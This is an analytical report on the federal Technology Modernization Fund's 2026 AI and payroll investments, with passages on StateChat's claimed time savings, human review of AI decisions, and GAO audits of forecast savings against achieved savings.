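The project could be worthwhile even at the lower value. At $47 an hour, saving 100,000 hours a year would be worth $4.7 million annually, which would exceed the $17.3 million investment in a little under four years. At $150 an hour, it would take just over one year. Both calculations leave out running costs and assume that the project actually saves those hours.

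### How solid StateChat's hours are

StateChat is the best available guide to whether State can meet the new forecast, but the published estimates of the time it saves are inconsistent. The fund says the chatbot saves 20,000 hours a week across its top uses, or about 1 million hours a year, and projects savings of nearly 2 million hours for 2026. It also says users save an average of two hours a week. If all 62,000 users saved that much every week, the total would be about 6.4 million hours a year.

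These figures may cover different groups. Many people with an account probably use the chatbot rarely, and the top uses are only some of the uses. But the estimates of 1 million and 6.4 million hours are too far apart to use without knowing what each one counts.

The reported savings from StateChat are based on a voluntary survey, and people who like a tool are more likely to answer questions about it. Of the 3,700 employees who began the survey, 2,706 gave usable answers, and 90 percent of the regular users among them reported saving time. State acknowledged that the results do not support statistical conclusions about the whole workforce. The survey is good evidence that many employees find StateChat useful, but it does not reliably measure how many hours the tool saves.

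In its case study, the fund reports that StateChat has "98% adoption across global posts." MeriTalk's *State Dept releases GenAI playbook* explains that this is the share of diplomatic posts where people use the chatbot, not the share of employees who use it.

State could get better evidence for the agents from its help-desk records, which should show when each request arrived, when staff resolved it and whether the employee had to ask again. It could give the agents to some teams a few months before others and compare the results.

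### Transportation's complaint system

The Transportation Department's $3.8 million project is smaller and easier to define. It would add AI to the system that the Office of Aviation Consumer Protection uses to handle complaints against airlines. The AI would sort complaints into categories, detect duplicates and help staff extract records that the public has requested.

An earlier Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) investment of $8.0 million paid for the Department of Transportation's new aviation consumer complaint system. Complaints in 2022 were 400 percent above the annual average for the five years before the pandemic, according to the TMF's *Protecting aviation consumers and streamlining regulated entity interactions through human-centered design*. The department announced the system in August 2025, shortly after launching it, in *USDOT Modernizes Aviation Consumer Complaint System*.

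According to the fund's page on the earlier project, GSA transferred the full $8.0 million, but the department has spent only $3.2 million. If those figures are current, the department has about $4.9 million left, which is more than the second project's total cost. The department may need that money for planned work on the original system, but the fund should still explain why the money could not cover the AI.

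The fund forecasts that the new project will help staff identify trends in complaints up to 80 percent faster and answer records requests in up to 75 percent less time. These figures are maximums, so the typical improvement could be much smaller.

The forecast about complaint trends is plausible because sorting complaints is the main obstacle to spotting them. If an airline starts wrongly refusing refunds, staff can see the pattern only after someone has put the complaints in the same category. The forecast of a 75 percent reduction in response time for records requests is harder to achieve. Suppose a request takes 20 working days, with 8 spent finding documents and 12 deciding what the department can lawfully release. Even if AI found the documents instantly, the response time would fall by only 40 percent. For a 75 percent reduction, the search would have to take at least 15 of the 20 days,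 or AI would have to speed up other steps as well.

The department can test the sorting cheaply because staff have already categorized past complaints. It could have the AI sort a few thousand of them and compare its categories with the ones staff chose. It should report the results by category, since an AI that sorts common baggage complaints well could still miss rare complaints about discrimination or the treatment of disabled passengers.

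Under OMB's definition, using AI to sort complaints is probably not high-impact if staff still decide each case. Using it to detect duplicates is closer to high-impact. If the AI wrongly marks a complaint as a duplicate and staff close it, the AI's output has in effect determined that nobody will look into that traveler's problem.

### What reviewing every decision would involve

The fund promises that a person will review each automated decision in both projects, and that the State Department will follow the minimum risk practices in its project. How much protection the review gives depends on what the reviewer can see.

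A reviewer can easily catch a wrong category by reading the complaint next to the AI's label, or a false duplicate if both complaints are on the screen. Omissions are much harder to catch. If AI finds 40 documents for a records request and misses five, the reviewer sees 40 relevant documents and no sign of a problem. An important cable missing from a research summary is just as hard to notice without repeating the research.

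The timing of review matters more with agents. If a reviewer checks a help-desk agent's proposed change to an employee's access rights before it takes effect, the reviewer can stop a mistake, but a day later the wrong person may already have opened the files. The promise also does not define a decision. To fix one account, an agent might read the request, check the employee's identity, choose a remedy, change a setting and close the ticket, and staff could approve all five steps or only the last.

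Review uses up some of the time the AI saves. Suppose State's 100,000 hours come from 500,000 tasks that each used to take 12 minutes, and that the forecast does not already allow for review.

| Review time per task | Hours spent on review | Hours still saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8,300 | 91,700 |
| 3 minutes | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 6 minutes | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 12 minutes | 100,000 | 0 |

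In the 2025 survey, some StateChat users who reported no time savings blamed the time they spent verifying the chatbot's answers.

Faster review costs less but probably catches fewer mistakes. People who check a computer's suggestions tend to accept them too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. This is especially a risk when mistakes are rare. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, a reviewer sees 49 correct results for every wrong one and can easily stop reading carefully. At that rate, 500,000 tasks would produce 10,000 mistakes, and reviewers who caught 80 percent of them would still miss 2,000.

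State has used a cheaper method before. In a project to declassify old diplomatic cables, AI had reviewed 450,000 of them by mid-2024. The State Department's *State AI Pilot Results June 24 2024* (2024) reports that people checked samples for quality and read the cables on which the model had low confidence. This focuses human review on doubtful cases, but it depends on the model's confidence being a reliable guide to them. The samples help catch mistakes made with high confidence.

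The Transportation Security Administration relies on people even less. Robles (2026) reported in *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* that the agency's AI agent handles about 100,000 conversations a month, and that the vendor, Salesforce, says it resolves 96 percent of them without passing them to a person, which would leave about 4,000 for staff. That rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a traveler who accepts a wrong answer doesn't ask for a person.

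Federal officials disagree about how much human review is realistic. Rojas, the USDA official, no longer had the staff to keep people involved in AI tasks. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at U.S. Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same October event, favored human involvement and said agencies remain responsible for the consequences of the tools they hand over.

Whether a person should review every action an AI agent takes depends on the task. Full review makes sense when the agent is new, or when a mistake could expose sensitive data or be hard to reverse. For a low-risk task with a long record of accuracy, a random sample is probably enough. The agencies could test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known mistakes among the real results and counting how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, an approval doesn't show that the reviewer checked the work.

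The result also matters for OMB's rules because, if reviewers accept nearly all of the AI's output, that output is arguably the principal basis for the decision, even though a person formally makes it.

### Funding adoption now

The case for funding AI adoption quickly is that the tools already help and preparation takes years. Steven Bradbury, the deputy secretary of transportation, said AI had cut the time the department takes to produce software from 18 months to 18 weeks, according to Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026). He did not say how similar the projects he was comparing were. If the State Department's two to three years of groundwork is typical, an agency that starts in 2027 may not have a tool in regular use before 2030.

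Posilkin told an August 2026 forum that she had at first doubted StateChat because of the State Department's sensitive data, and that such caution had sometimes kept government from taking important steps, Will reported. She praised the department for managing the risk through small pilots and extensive testing.

Many agencies are adopting AI without the fund. Generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). The fund does the most good where an agency could not otherwise start, which supports helping small agencies more than it supports a second investment at State.

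The Foreign Service Journal writer also doubted the need for expensive custom systems, arguing that the best gains at State come from tools it already has, such as the AI assistant in Google's office software. That software has a list price of $36 a month per user. The writer's argument is stronger for a small office than for the whole department. Licenses for 62,000 people would cost about $27 million a year at that price, more than either of State's TMF investments, although they would also include email and other office programs.

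In June 2026, Posilkin said that AI's effect on how people write code was increasing some concerns about governance and about agencies' ability to manage information. She was arguing that the fund needed more money, but those concerns are also one of the main reasons for caution about what the fund should buy.

State's plan to let employees build their own agents illustrates the concern. State's AI platform already supports more than 120 employee-built projects. Each new agent needs an owner, limits on what it can open or change, and someone to repair or remove it when its creator moves to another post. AI makes agents much faster to build, but it doesn't speed up all of this supervision as much. An employee could also build a harmless tool that colleagues later use for personnel decisions, which would bring it under OMB's high-impact rules without anyone planning for it.

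Agencies that adopt AI also need a way to tell which AI material they must keep as federal records. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether material is a record depends on how an agency uses it, including whether staff rely on it in making decisions. Two identical AI summaries could therefore have different legal status.

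These problems do not justify waiting, because employees will keep using AI in the meantime, with or without good controls, but they do affect which projects the fund should prefer. Organized data, clear permissions and reliable logs will remain useful whichever AI model an agency buys in 2029, while a custom agent may be out of date before the agency finishes its five years of repayments. The Prepare track therefore offers the safest investments, although the preference for full repayment puts them at a disadvantage.

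The Board still has some influence over State's agents because GSA pays in stages. The Board could make the remaining transfers depend on whether State can list every agent in use, name the person responsible for each, and show how many planted mistakes its reviewers catch.

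## The projects announced in September 2026, compared with the calls

The fund added four investments to its website on September 30, including the State Department's agents. Will reported the amounts, which total about $83.4 million.

| Agency | Project | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Replace the National Finance Center's payroll system | $52.3 million | 62.7% |
| State | Add AI agents | $17.3 million | 20.7% |
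| Agriculture | Merge ten environmental review systems | $10.0 million | 12.0% |
| Transportation | Add AI to the airline complaint system | $3.8 million | 4.6% |

Payroll received about 63 percent of the money, the two AI projects 25 percent and permitting 12 percent, although permitting had its own call in July.

The total is about 42 percent of the $200 million that Posilkin said the fund had in July. Without the payroll project, the awards would have come to $31.1 million, less than the $40 million CBO had forecast.

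### The payroll system at the National Finance Center

The National Finance Center, a USDA office based in New Orleans, runs payroll for much of the government. It says it pays more than 590,000 federal employees. They work at more than 170 agencies, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *U.S. Department of Agriculture National Finance Center Modernization Assessment*.

The fund calls the center's payroll system "high risk" on its page "Saving taxpayers millions by upgrading payroll technology," which Will quoted. Maintenance costs are rising, and fewer and fewer programmers understand the aging code. The fund warns that a system failure or cyberattack could delay pay and benefits for hundreds of thousands of employees.

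These worries go back to at least 2023, when the Academy, a nonprofit that advises government, urged the center to modernize its technology, as described in Executive Gov's *Report Says USDA's National Finance Center Should Pursue IT Modernization*. In January 2025, USDA asked companies for ideas on replacing the center's human resources (HR) and payroll systems in its *NFC Forward Program RFI*.

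The fund had tried to modernize federal payroll before. In 2019 it awarded GSA $20.7 million for NewPay, a cloud-based payroll service meant for the whole government, according to FedScoop's *TMF Board awards $20.7M to accelerate GSA’s NewPay shared service*. GSA had already signed a $2.5 billion purchasing agreement with two teams of companies. Seven years later, the National Finance Center, one of the main payroll providers, still needs to replace its old system.

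IT Dashboard's *SO-OCFO-NFC-Payroll Services* gave the center's payroll technology a 4 in 2025, on a scale where 5 is the lowest risk. Chief information officers use these ratings mainly to judge whether an investment will meet its goals. The rating therefore does not necessarily contradict the fund's warning, because a well-managed payroll operation can still depend on code that few people know how to repair.

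The replacement will be "a cloud-based platform built around artificial intelligence and automation." That description leaves open what the AI would do. A paycheck has one correct amount under the pay rules, so ordinary software should calculate it. AI would be more useful for flagging unusual paychecks or answering employees' questions.

If the center pays 590,000 people every two weeks, it issues about 15.3 million paychecks a year, so even a 0.1 percent error rate would mean more than 15,000 wrong paychecks. The safest test is to run the old and new systems side by side for several pay periods and investigate every difference before switching.

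### How the payroll project depends on HR 2.0

The fund says the new system will be built on HR 2.0, the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) plan to rebuild federal HR systems. OMB and OPM set out the plan in December 2025 in OPM's *Creating Federal HR 2.0 by Consolidating Core Human Capital Management*. They want every agency to use one commercial system for core HR work by fiscal year 2028. OPM chose Oracle to supply it in June 2026. Wakeman (2026) reported in *OPM's long-planned HR overhaul moves ahead with $396M award to Oracle* that the system would replace more than 100 existing systems and serve 2 million employees.

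According to OPM's *Core HCM*, the Oracle platform will handle functions including employee records, personnel actions, and time and attendance, and will connect to separate payroll systems. When an employee gets a promotion, for example, the agency would record it in the Oracle platform. The payroll system would then receive the new salary and the hours worked, calculate taxes and deductions, and pay the employee.

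The National Finance Center provides personnel and payroll software to its customers. Under HR 2.0, the personnel work would move to Oracle's platform, while payroll could stay with the center. Agencies will move at different times, so the new payroll system will probably have to accept data for a while from both the old HR systems and the new platform.

The separation probably also explains why USDA could go ahead. OMB and OPM had told agencies to stop modernizing their own core HR systems unless they got an exception, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration outlines details for centralized HR effort*. OPM reviewed and endorsed the payroll plan, and the two agencies agreed to coordinate their milestones.

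An earlier TMF project shows the risk of modernizing without that coordination. The Department of Energy received $17 million in June 2024 to move its HR work to a cloud service for nearly 40,000 users. It had committed all of it by March 2026, according to the TMF's *Our investments*. By then OMB and OPM had decided to move every agency to a single platform, so Energy may have to replace its new system within a few years.

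Coordination makes the payroll project less likely to end that way, but it exposes the project to delays at OPM. The December plan called for at least eight agencies to begin using the core platform in fiscal year 2026, with each agency's move taking about eight months. An agency that began moving when OPM chose Oracle in June would not finish until about February 2027, well into the next fiscal year.

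It is also uncertain how many customers the National Finance Center will keep. In March 2026 OPM opened its own HR service center, whose services include payroll administration. *Modernizing HR Services by Establishing the OPM HR Shared Service Center* (Kupor, 2026) listed eight agencies and offices that would start moving to it in fiscal year 2027. Participation is voluntary, and an agency could use OPM's staff while the National Finance Center's software still produced its paychecks. But an HR expert quoted in FedManager's *OPM Launches Governmentwide HR Shared Services Center* asked what would happen to existing providers such as the National Finance Center.

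The center depends on its customers because their fees pay for its operations and USDA gives it no direct appropriation. If USDA repays the full $52.3 million over five years, it will owe about $10.5 million a year, nearly a quarter of the $43.9 million the center spent on payroll technology in fiscal year 2025. That is about $18 a year for each of the 590,000 employees. If agencies with a third of those employees left, the remaining customers would have to pay about $27 per employee.

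These amounts are manageable for a service that agencies can't do without, and the center already charges the agencies that benefit. The project is therefore a good fit for full repayment.

### Whether the payroll project answered a call

The payroll project could count as a response to the AI call, a response to the fund's general invitation, or a project it would have supported without any call.

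Will presented all four investments as a response to Posilkin's call for AI and permitting proposals. The fund's emphasis on AI and automation supports that reading, as does the AI call's focus on small agencies, many of which would benefit from a better shared payroll service.

The fund's reasons for acting immediately are the danger of missed paychecks, the maintenance costs and the shortage of programmers, not AI. Those problems would justify a new system even if it had no AI in it. On LinkedIn, Posilkin called the center "a true shared service" and the investment a "(niche/nerdy) dream come true."

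The project better fits the general invitation to propose ideas outside the two areas, since Congress created the fund largely to replace legacy systems like this one. It is unusually expensive, at more than twice the $25 million ceiling the fund advises for competitive proposals. The Board may have accepted the cost because so many agencies share the system.

It is also quite possible that USDA did not need a call to propose this project. It had been planning the work since at least January 2025, and the fund accepts proposals at any time. A $52.3 million project that requires OPM's agreement would be hard to prepare in the two weeks before the July 24 deadline. However, the final plan may have been recent, since OPM chose the HR 2.0 vendor only in June.

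On balance, the payroll project looks like the fund's traditional work, with AI as one feature. Whether it is counted as an AI project greatly changes what the calls appear to have produced.

| Way of counting | Money for AI and permitting | Share of $83.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll counts as an AI project | $83.4 million | 100% |
| Payroll does not count | $31.1 million | 37% |
| Payroll does not count, nor does State, which probably applied before the calls | $13.8 million | 17% |

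### When the projects began

The fund lists the State Department's project as having started in July 2026. Even a July 31 start would have come only 24 days after the calls appeared and a week after the deadline. A project that started at the end of July on the fund's usual schedule of 24 to 36 weeks would have entered the process between late November 2025 and mid-February 2026.

State's September 2025 data and AI strategy already included agentic AI for administrative work, MeriTalk reported. FedScoop reported that State had also just launched custom versions of its chatbot and that diplomatic missions were designing their own tools. One part of the new project extends that work by letting employees build agents.

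State might have started the project in July with its own money and received the fund's approval later, which would weaken this inference. Listed start dates in the fund's portfolio don't always coincide with payments. A $28.4 million nuclear security project at the Department of Energy had a start date of December 2025, but GSA had transferred nothing to it by March 2026. Even so, State had a project under way by the end of July, so it must have planned the work before the calls or extremely quickly after them.

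State has already received more than half of its award, but the transfers don't show whether it has used the money. For example, by March 2026 GSA had transferred about $5 million of a $6.05 million award (83 percent) to the Armed Forces Retirement Home, but the home had committed only about $857,000.

Other agencies besides State also started early. The table gives the earliest known public sign of each project and how long before the July 7 calls it appeared.

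| Project | Earliest known sign | Time before the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | USDA's request for ideas, January 2025 | Nearly 18 months |
| State's AI agents | State's data and AI strategy, September 2025 | About 9 months |
| Environmental reviews | USDA's notice of what is probably the same platform, January 2026 | Nearly 6 months |
| Airline complaints | No separate plan known, but it extends a system the fund had already paid for | Not known |

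The dates suggest that the fund mostly financed work agencies already wanted to do, and offer little evidence that the calls led agencies to come up with new projects. The calls may still have persuaded USDA or Transportation to apply for funding for work they had already planned. Early planning is also to be expected of "shovel-ready" projects.

Posilkin described the new projects similarly in August, telling Will they were "pretty consistent" with the fund's previous work and reflected a large unmet need.

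### Awards after September

Posilkin wrote after the September announcement that she was excited for "more to come in the quarter ahead" (October through December). In August she had been even more enthusiastic about the fund's pipeline than about the projects the Board was deciding on.

No further award appears to have become public by early December 2026. The fund may have approved projects it has not yet listed, since it added State's project to its website about two months after the project's listed start date. It announces investments on a rolling basis, so a July proposal could still appear in a later group. Any July proposals still awaiting a final vote have very little time before the December 11 cutoff.

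### What is not public about the selection

The fund has not published how many agencies answered the July calls, how much money they requested, or which proposals the Board rejected. It is also unclear which of the four winning projects were submitted in response to the calls and which were already under review.

Without those numbers, nobody outside the fund can calculate a success rate. Permitting's 12 percent share is just as hard to interpret. If agencies requested only $10 million for permitting, the fund met all of the demand, which would point to a shortage of proposals. If they requested $300 million, it met about 3 percent, which would point to a shortage of money or a Board that preferred other work.

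The same gap makes it impossible to tell whether the short deadline kept small agencies out, although those that buy payroll services from the National Finance Center will benefit from the largest award. It is also impossible to tell from the awards how much weight the Board gave to readiness. That would require comparing the winners with the proposals the Board turned down, and some proposals that did not win in September may still be under consideration.

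The fund has the records to answer much of this. In August, Posilkin said she had considered building an AI model from every proposal the fund had received and the outcome of each. Publishing the number of proposals for each call, the total requested, and the number from small agencies would be much simpler, and the fund could do it without naming any agency it had refused.

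## Savings, avoided costs and hours saved

Most of the benefits the fund forecasts for its September projects are savings in staff time, such as 1.8 million hours a year at USDA. The $15 million forecast for State's AI agents is also an estimate of the value of time saved. The fund promises lower spending only for the payroll system. Will quoted it as saying the system would save taxpayers "millions," with no more specific figure.

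### Three totals from one project

Cost savings are reductions in an agency's spending from its level before the project. Cost avoidance is future spending that the agency no longer needs to make. Time saved is the hours that staff or the public no longer spend on a task.

OMB's general definition of savings is slightly looser than the one in its TMF guidelines. Under the general definition, agencies compare spending with the "projected level of costs," according to GAO, so an agency that expected its bill to rise from $10 million to $12 million could count $2 million as saved if the bill stayed at $10 million. The TMF guidelines ask agencies to compare with their activities before modernization instead.

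Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year on an old system, and the replacement costs $9 million a year to run. The old system would have needed $5 million of new servers next year. The replacement also saves each of 800 employees an hour a week, or about 40,000 hours a year in total. The agency values each hour at $60.

| Benefit | First-year value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost savings: lower running costs | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
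| Cost avoidance: no new servers | $5.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Time saved: 40,000 hours | $2.4 million | $8.4 million |

The agency could truthfully report $1 million, $6 million or $8.4 million. Only the $1 million is money already in its budget that it could use to repay the fund. The employees still earn the same pay, so the 40,000 hours saved let them do more work but don't reduce spending. If the agency left 19 vacant jobs unfilled because of the time saved, the hours would become cost savings, but it would have to count them only once. The total would fall to $3.4 million in the second year, because the agency can avoid buying the servers only once.

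Avoided costs are the hardest of the three to check, because they depend on something that didn't happen. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists several benefits of a $20 million security project at the Department of Education. Two are annual savings of $300,000 on remote access support and $520,000 from moving networks. Another is "$2M-$4.5M cost avoidance per potential breach." Its total value depends on how many breaches there would have been without the project, which nobody knows.

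### GAO's July 2026 audit

GAO published its fourth audit of the fund on July 23, 2026, the day before proposals were due. The audit covered the 68 unclassified projects funded by June 2, 2025. GAO asked the agency behind each project how it had estimated its savings, reviewed the supporting documents and compared the figures with GSA's data to find obvious errors. The results are therefore the agencies' own figures, which GAO checked but did not measure independently.

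Agencies expected 24 of the projects to save about $1.06 billion in total and 37 to save nothing. They had canceled the other seven. The $13.5 million saved so far was about 1.3 percent of the expected savings.

GAO compared results with forecasts only for completed projects with at least one full fiscal year to produce savings. A project missed its target if its final savings fell short by 10 percent or more. If a project was still producing savings, GAO compared its savings in the first full year with the forecast for that year. Six projects qualified, and two met their targets or were on track.

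| Completed project | TMF investment | Expected savings | Achieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor: certification forms | $3.5 million | $6.5 million | $1.6 million | On track through 2029 |
| US Agency for International Development (USAID): network security | $5.7 million | $135,299 | $137,000 | Met |
| Agriculture: produce inspection | $8.0 million | $5.2 million | $3.6 million | Missed |
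| Agriculture: cloud adoption | $220,000 | $943,720 | $573,119 | Missed |
| GSA: application modernization | $7.3 million | $1.3 million | $556,000 | Missed |
| Housing and Urban Development: mainframe migration | $13.9 million | $48.2 million | $0 | Not on track |

The GSA and produce inspection projects fell short of their savings targets after their teams dropped planned work. Agriculture's cloud project produced its savings early, and they did not recur. USAID met its target because the target was tiny, then canceled the project in February 2025. Meeting a savings target is therefore weak evidence that a project was a good investment.

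The four projects other than Labor and Housing and Urban Development (HUD) achieved about 65 percent of their combined target. Labor is excluded because it is still producing savings. Including HUD lowers the share to about 9 percent. Six projects are too few to estimate the whole fund's success rate reliably, but four of the six fell well outside GAO's margin.

### Most of the money is expected late and from three projects

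Three projects account for about $849 million, or 80 percent, of the expected savings:

- Agriculture's network modernization, $578.8 million
- Veterans Affairs' identity system, $210.4 million
- The Office of Personnel Management's retirement systems, $60.2 million

The other 21 projects expect about $10 million each on average.

GAO did not find the small savings surprising, given the agencies' schedules. About 98.3 percent of the expected savings are from 21 projects that plan to finish producing savings in fiscal year 2027 or later. Twelve of those projects, which account for $763 million, plan to finish in 2030 or later.

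The schedules explain only part of the gap, however, because a project that finishes in 2030 may be due to start saving money much earlier. Only eight projects, expecting about $129 million, planned to start producing savings in fiscal year 2026 or later. Projects expecting the other $930 million or so should have started producing savings by the end of September 2025, and by June of that year the whole portfolio had saved $13.5 million. Agencies may have expected small savings at first and much larger ones later, but they still have to achieve nearly all of the total.

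Agriculture's network project is the clearest example. It received $64 million from the fund and had saved $4 million by June 2025. It would have to save an average of about $92 million a year to reach its forecast by the end of fiscal year 2031.

### The Housing and Urban Development mainframe

In August 2018, HUD began a project to move its work from an old Unisys mainframe to the cloud. The fund invested $13.85 million, and HUD expected to save $48.16 million through fiscal year 2029, about three and a half times the investment.

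In its December 2023 audit, GAO reported that HUD's project had saved $7.38 million in the first year after completion, compared with HUD's forecast of $8 million. The shortfall was within the 10 percent margin, and the project accounted for half of all the savings GAO had found across the fund.

In March 2026 HUD officials told GAO that the project had not saved any money compared with the costs before it began, and never would. The department spent less each year after leaving the mainframe, but the move to the cloud and the transition between the two systems both cost more than planned, which fully offset the savings.

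The two audits can both be right about different costs. If an agency stops paying $8 million a year for a mainframe but spends the same amount on everything that replaces it, it cuts $8 million a year from the old system's costs but has no net savings. GAO did not publish HUD's yearly costs, so it is unclear how much of the increase was temporary.

That same month, Posilkin (2026) still described upgraded HUD systems as "saving $8 million annually" in *Congress reauthorized the Technology Modernization Fund through the fiscal year*. Posilkin did not name the mainframe project, but the amount matches the project's first-year forecast.

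The project was meant to pay for itself and did not. It may still have been worth doing, because depending on an aging mainframe is a growing risk and HUD no longer runs this one.

### Veterans Affairs and the $1.06 billion total

Veterans Affairs (VA) received $10.55 million in 2022 to modernize how it verifies veterans' identities online, and expected to save $210.4 million. In June 2026, while commenting on a draft of GAO's audit, VA officials cut the estimate to $35 million over fiscal years 2025 through 2028. They explained that the department was still paying for identity verification licenses that it had left out of the earlier estimate.

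The new figure is still more than three times the investment, but VA cut the second-largest forecast in the portfolio by 83 percent only four years after the project began.

GAO reported the revision in a note and left the $1.06 billion total unchanged, because the total describes what agencies expected in June 2025. Updating the total by subtracting the $175 million difference leaves about $885 million. The total probably also includes HUD's $48 million, because officials gave up on it nine months after the date of GAO's data. Subtracting that as well would leave about $836 million.

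Either way, the expected savings are now smaller than the $1.03 billion the fund invested, while GAO's published total was slightly larger. Without Agriculture's network project, the expected savings would be about $258 million, a quarter of the investment, so whether the fund saves the government money overall now depends mainly on that project. Agencies never expected most of the projects to save money, so a total below $1.03 billion does not by itself mean the fund has failed.

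HUD and VA both gave too little weight in their forecasts to what they would have to keep paying, or start paying, once the new system was running. Errors in these costs have an especially large effect on forecast savings because savings are the difference between two large numbers. For example, an agency that replaces a system costing $20 million a year with one it expects to cost $16 million will forecast $4 million in annual savings, but it will save nothing if the new system costs 25 percent more than expected.

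### Why the total is lower than in 2023

In December 2023, GAO counted $14.8 million in savings from eight projects, using data from February of that year. By then, the fund had invested $636 million in 37 projects. By June 2025, it had funded 31 more projects, but total savings had fallen to $13.5 million.

A running total of savings should fall only if someone corrects it. HUD's $7.4 million is missing from the later list for the reasons its officials gave. The list also omits Education's $3.6 million and smaller amounts from the Department of Homeland Security and the Selective Service System. These four agencies had accounted for about $12 million of the 2023 total. Labor's figure fell from $1.8 million to $1.6 million, even though the department had two more years to save.

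GAO explains only the HUD change. The other changes may reflect stricter accounting or a change in which benefits count as savings, rather than projects that stopped working. First-year savings in this portfolio have been a poor predictor of the final result.

Agencies also lower their savings forecasts during projects, which makes the final targets easier to meet. Agriculture cut the scope of its cloud project in 2019 and reduced its expected savings by $14.6 million. GAO's 2026 audit measured the project against a savings target of less than $1 million and found that it still fell short.

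### The fund's 378 million hours and $12 billion

Posilkin describes the fund's results far more favorably. Her March 2026 commentary credited the fund with 378 million work hours saved and "$12 billion in estimated cost savings and efficiency gains," without saying which years the figures covered. Will reported that in August she told a forum that both figures came from fiscal year 2024 alone and called the $12 billion a return on investment.

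Neither account explains how the fund calculated the figures, which do not appear in its annual report for that year. Posilkin said in August that results for fiscal year 2025 would come out in about a month, but the fund does not appear to have released them by early December.

Without a method to examine, the best available test of the figures is whether they are plausible. At 2,080 hours a year, 378 million hours is the work of about 182,000 full-time employees, or about 9 percent of the 2 million federal employees the government's planned HR system will serve. It is also 210 times the hours the fund expects the USDA permitting platform to save. Saving that much time would be an extraordinary result for about $1 billion of projects, most of which are unfinished.

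The figure is easier to believe if it includes the public's time, although Posilkin described the hours as freeing federal employees to serve the public. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Our impact* page, its projects help 52 million people and businesses who use Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, and 43 million student loan borrowers. If each of them saved four hours a year, the total would be about 380 million hours. But four hours is a lot to save on signing in to websites, and the student loan project started only in May 2024.

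Dividing $12 billion by 378 million hours gives about $32 an hour, a believable value for people's time. Most of the $12 billion may therefore be the same hours expressed in dollars. If so, it would be a mistake to add the two figures or to treat the $12 billion as money the government can spend.

Some of the fund's smaller figures, including HUD's $8 million a year, appear to be forecasts presented as results. Posilkin also wrote that the produce inspection project was saving $1.72 million annually, which is exactly a third of the $5.16 million Agriculture originally expected. The project saved $3.59 million, and GAO lists no further savings.

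Posilkin's commentary lists a "79 percent increase in customer satisfaction," which may also misstate an earlier figure. The Technology Modernization Fund wrote in its 2024 annual report that 79 percent of its investments were expected to increase user satisfaction. The matching numbers could be a coincidence, but the Fund's figure is the share of investments expected to raise satisfaction, not the amount by which satisfaction rose.

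The Technology Modernization Fund still lists a USAID customer management system as saving 50,000 staff hours a year. GAO lists that project as canceled, and USAID had stopped administering its programs by July 2025.

The $12 billion figure may be right. The fund could settle the question by publishing the figure for each project, with the number of users, the hours saved per user and the value placed on an hour. Until it does, the total should count for little in judging whether the fund works.

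### GSA's objection to counting only savings

In a letter quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little*, GSA Administrator Edward Forst objected to GAO separating savings from avoided costs. He argued that this "understates the full financial benefit generated by TMF investments" because it leaves out large sums that agencies did not have to spend. He added that the projects also save time and improve security.

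GAO agreed that including avoided costs would raise the total. It replied that the audit covers cost savings because the 2017 Act requires GAO to report on them.

Forst has a good point, and a customs project illustrates it. In 2023, U.S. Customs and Border Protection planned to avoid about $17.3 million a year in mainframe contract costs by moving a payment collection system to the cloud. If it did, the costs avoided in one year would exceed all the savings GAO found in 2026. The agency had also reported $51.6 million in expected savings, close to three years of those contract costs. Yet the 2026 audit lists the project among the completed ones with no expected savings. Someone probably reclassified the benefit as cost avoidance, which removed it from the savings total without changing what the project did.

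The distinction between savings and avoided costs still matters to Congress, which appropriates actual dollars. An auditor can check savings against an agency's accounts. An avoided cost depends on the agency's estimate of what it would otherwise have spent, and the agency has a reason to estimate high. Avoided costs also help less with repayment unless the agency had already budgeted for them.

Forst's argument also does not explain the HUD and VA cases. Both agencies forecast cost savings, the category that GAO audits, and their forecasts were wrong.

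The law allows the fund to report more than GAO does. The fund could publish savings, avoided costs and hours saved as separate totals, each after subtracting the new system's costs. That would address Forst's complaint better than a single $12 billion figure, because readers could decide how much to trust each total.

Missing data may be the harder problem. GovCIO Media & Research's *TMF Tightens Scrutiny as Agencies Prove Modernization ROI* quotes Posilkin as saying that the fund often sees projects that "have not built a baseline." She said that without one, an agency cannot quantify savings, avoided costs or operational improvements. She was criticizing proposals, but if funded projects also lack baselines, any total for the whole portfolio is doubtful, including hers.

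### What the record implies for the 2026 forecasts

The past forecasts that missed were too high, often by a wide margin, so it would be prudent to expect less from the new projects than the fund predicts. The size of any shortfall matters more for some projects than for others.

USDA's permitting platform would recover its $10 million cost in a little over a year even if it saved only a tenth of the forecast hours. That would be 180,000 hours a year, worth about $8.5 million at the $47 an hour that the fund used for StateChat. State's agents have less room for error. A tenth of their forecast would be 10,000 hours a year, worth $470,000 at the same rate, against an investment of $17.3 million.

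Both projects could also succeed completely without adding anything to GAO's total. GAO would count savings at USDA only if the department spent less on staff, contractors or the ten old systems. The department should therefore separately estimate how much it will save by switching off those systems.

The payroll project is the most similar to HUD's because both move an old, costly system to the cloud. Its forecast of "millions" is too vague to test against a 10 percent margin. A useful forecast would state the current system's yearly cost, then subtract the cloud bill, the cost of running both systems during the switch and the cost of any old licenses the National Finance Center will keep. HUD and VA left out or underestimated these kinds of costs.

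Outside checks on the new projects are not guaranteed. The fund's authority was due to expire in September, and GAO wrote in July that its audit that month would be its last of the projects under the 2017 Act unless the fund was reauthorized.

### Why older projects are an imperfect guide to AI

None of the projects completed by June 2025 was an AI project, and the fund's AI investments, including StateChat, were all still active. Of the six completed projects that GAO tested, five replaced or moved existing systems and one improved network security.

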